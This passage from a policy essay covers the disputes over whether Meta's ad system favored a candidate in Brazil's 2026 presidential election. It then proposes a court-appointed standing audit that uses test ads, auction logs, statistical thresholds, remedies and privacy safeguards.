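Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign also had complaints. It asked to join the case and wanted the court to curb negative ads on Meta, according to Fonseca's *Flávio Bolsonaro Asks Court to Curb Meta Ads* (2026). Lula's campaign went further and asked the court to disqualify Bolsonaro's ticket, according to TARDE's *Lula aciona TSE contra Meta e pede cassação da chapa* (2026).

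Two days before the runoff, Common Dreams' *Research Shows Meta Algorithm 'Actively Boosting' Bolsonaro Ahead of Brazil Election* (2026) reported research that supported the accusation. A court weighing such research would need to know what baseline it used and whether it separated ads from ordinary posts. A candidate's posts can spread further because more people share them, even if the platform doesn't boost them.

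Lula won on October 25, but his win doesn't show whether Meta's systems favored anyone. By November 14, Meta faced 11 cases in the electoral court about the presidential election, according to Imirante's *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (2026). They concern suspected algorithmic interference, false content and compliance with election rules.

### A standing election audit

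Brazil already had a reporting system. Meta (2024) filed a report with the electoral court on its measures to protect that year's local elections, following a plan it had published in August. But a company's report on its own measures can't settle a dispute about individual auctions. A standing audit would collect evidence about those auctions throughout every campaign, before anyone makes an accusation.

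An election authority or court should choose the auditor and charge the platforms for the work, so that the auditor doesn't depend on a platform for future business. The audit could work as follows:

1. **Fix the test ads.** Before the campaign, the auditor prepares three pairs of ads, each with one ad per side, and a neutral ad. The auditor deposits them with the court in sealed form, together with the analysis plan.
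2. **Keep to a schedule.** Each pair runs every week for 12 weeks, once with the reach objective and once with the traffic objective. Each ad has ten copies with about 1,000 viewers each.
3. **Log real auctions.** The platform keeps a random sample of auctions in which a political ad was eligible, including those the ad lost, until all legal challenges have ended.
4. **Measure true response rates.** For a small random share of users, the platform delivers political ads without using its relevance predictions.
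5. **Publish the results.** The auditor publishes the method before the campaign, confirmed findings during it, and all results afterward, including those that show no skew.

The test ads need a legal basis. Brazil, for example, lets only parties, coalitions and candidates pay to promote election content. An auditor there would need an exemption, or the parties would have to place the ads.

The log should contain these fields:

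| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Eligible users, as group totals, and the ad's targeting settings | The baseline, and what the advertiser chose |
| The advertiser's bid and the bid the software entered | Whether budget or pacing caused the loss |
| Predicted action rate and quality score | Whether relevance caused the loss |
| The best rival's total value | Whether competition caused the loss |
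| Winner, price and whether the user clicked | The result, and the accuracy of the prediction |
| Objective, placement, time and model version | Whether a setting or software update changed delivery |
| Errors, blocks and account restrictions | Whether the ad could enter the auction at all |

The last field should cover failed attempts to create ads as well as auctions. That data would have resolved the main question about October 9 in Brazil within hours.

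### Thresholds and responses

If identical copies vary by the 3 points assumed earlier, a gap above roughly 4 points between two ads would be significant at the 99% level. At $15 per 1,000 people, each comparison costs $300. The full schedule of 72 comparisons (three pairs × two objectives × 12 weeks) costs about $21,600, plus a little for the neutral ad.

If no skew existed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 72 comparisons would be about 52%. That chance falls to about 0.3% if the auditor confirms a finding only when the same pair, under the same objective, shows a significant gap in the same direction two weeks running. This assumes that the weeks are independent, so the auditor should use fresh copies and different users each week.

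| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One significant gap | Wait for the next round, and check that the ads ran properly |
| The same gap in the next round | Publish it, and obtain the logs for those ads within three days |
| One candidate's penalty for reaching the other side exceeds the rival's by 10% or more, two rounds running | The court hears the platform's explanation and can order a temporary remedy |
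| A fault blocks one campaign's ads | The platform reports it the same day and restores the measured loss |
| Logs are missing or contradict each other | The court can impose a fine and send an inspector |

The 10% threshold is a political choice, and the authority should make it before the campaign, after hearing from all parties. The authority should also require the difference to be statistically significant, since prices vary by chance.

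Measuring the loss matters because a remedy based on a guess can create a new imbalance. Suppose a fault cuts a campaign's reach from 100,000 people to 90,000. Doubling its reach, as Lula's campaign requested, would bring it to 180,000, which is 80% more than it would have had without the fault.

### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

An audit of political skew needs some information about people's politics, which a government or platform could abuse. Where voter files are not public, the auditor can use election results by area instead. Suppose the ads target some towns where Lula won 75% of the vote and others where he won 25%. A 10-point gap between his supporters and Bolsonaro's would appear as a 5-point gap between the towns. This halves the test's sensitivity, but the auditor doesn't have to label any individual. Using several pairs of towns in different states would limit the effect of regional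 tastes.

For the logs, the platform can group users by area in a secure system and release only totals with random noise added. The noise has little effect on accuracy in large groups. If each party's count has noise with a standard deviation of 10, a party's measured share of an ad's viewers would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 viewers and less than 0.1 points with 10,000. The auditor should also withhold totals for very small groups and delete the detailed records once the legal challenges are over.

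An auditor can explain why an ad lost from the bid, prediction, quality score and result of each sampled auction. This doesn't require the model's code, which weakens the trade secrecy objection. Campaigns also have secrets to protect, since a rival could use live bids to copy their strategy. The auditor can examine the records in a secure facility and publish only delivery gaps, prices and error rates until the election is over.

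A platform could also try to recognize the test ads and deliver them more evenly than real ones. The auditor could make that harder by copying real campaign ads and placing some of the copies through established party accounts. The auditor should compare the predictions logged for the test ads with those for similar real ads, because a large difference would suggest special treatment.

Campaigns have reasons to make false complaints. A candidate could target ads only at supporters, then accuse the platform of hiding them from everyone else. Anyone who complains should therefore have to give the auditor the ad's targeting, budget and objective before the court considers a remedy.
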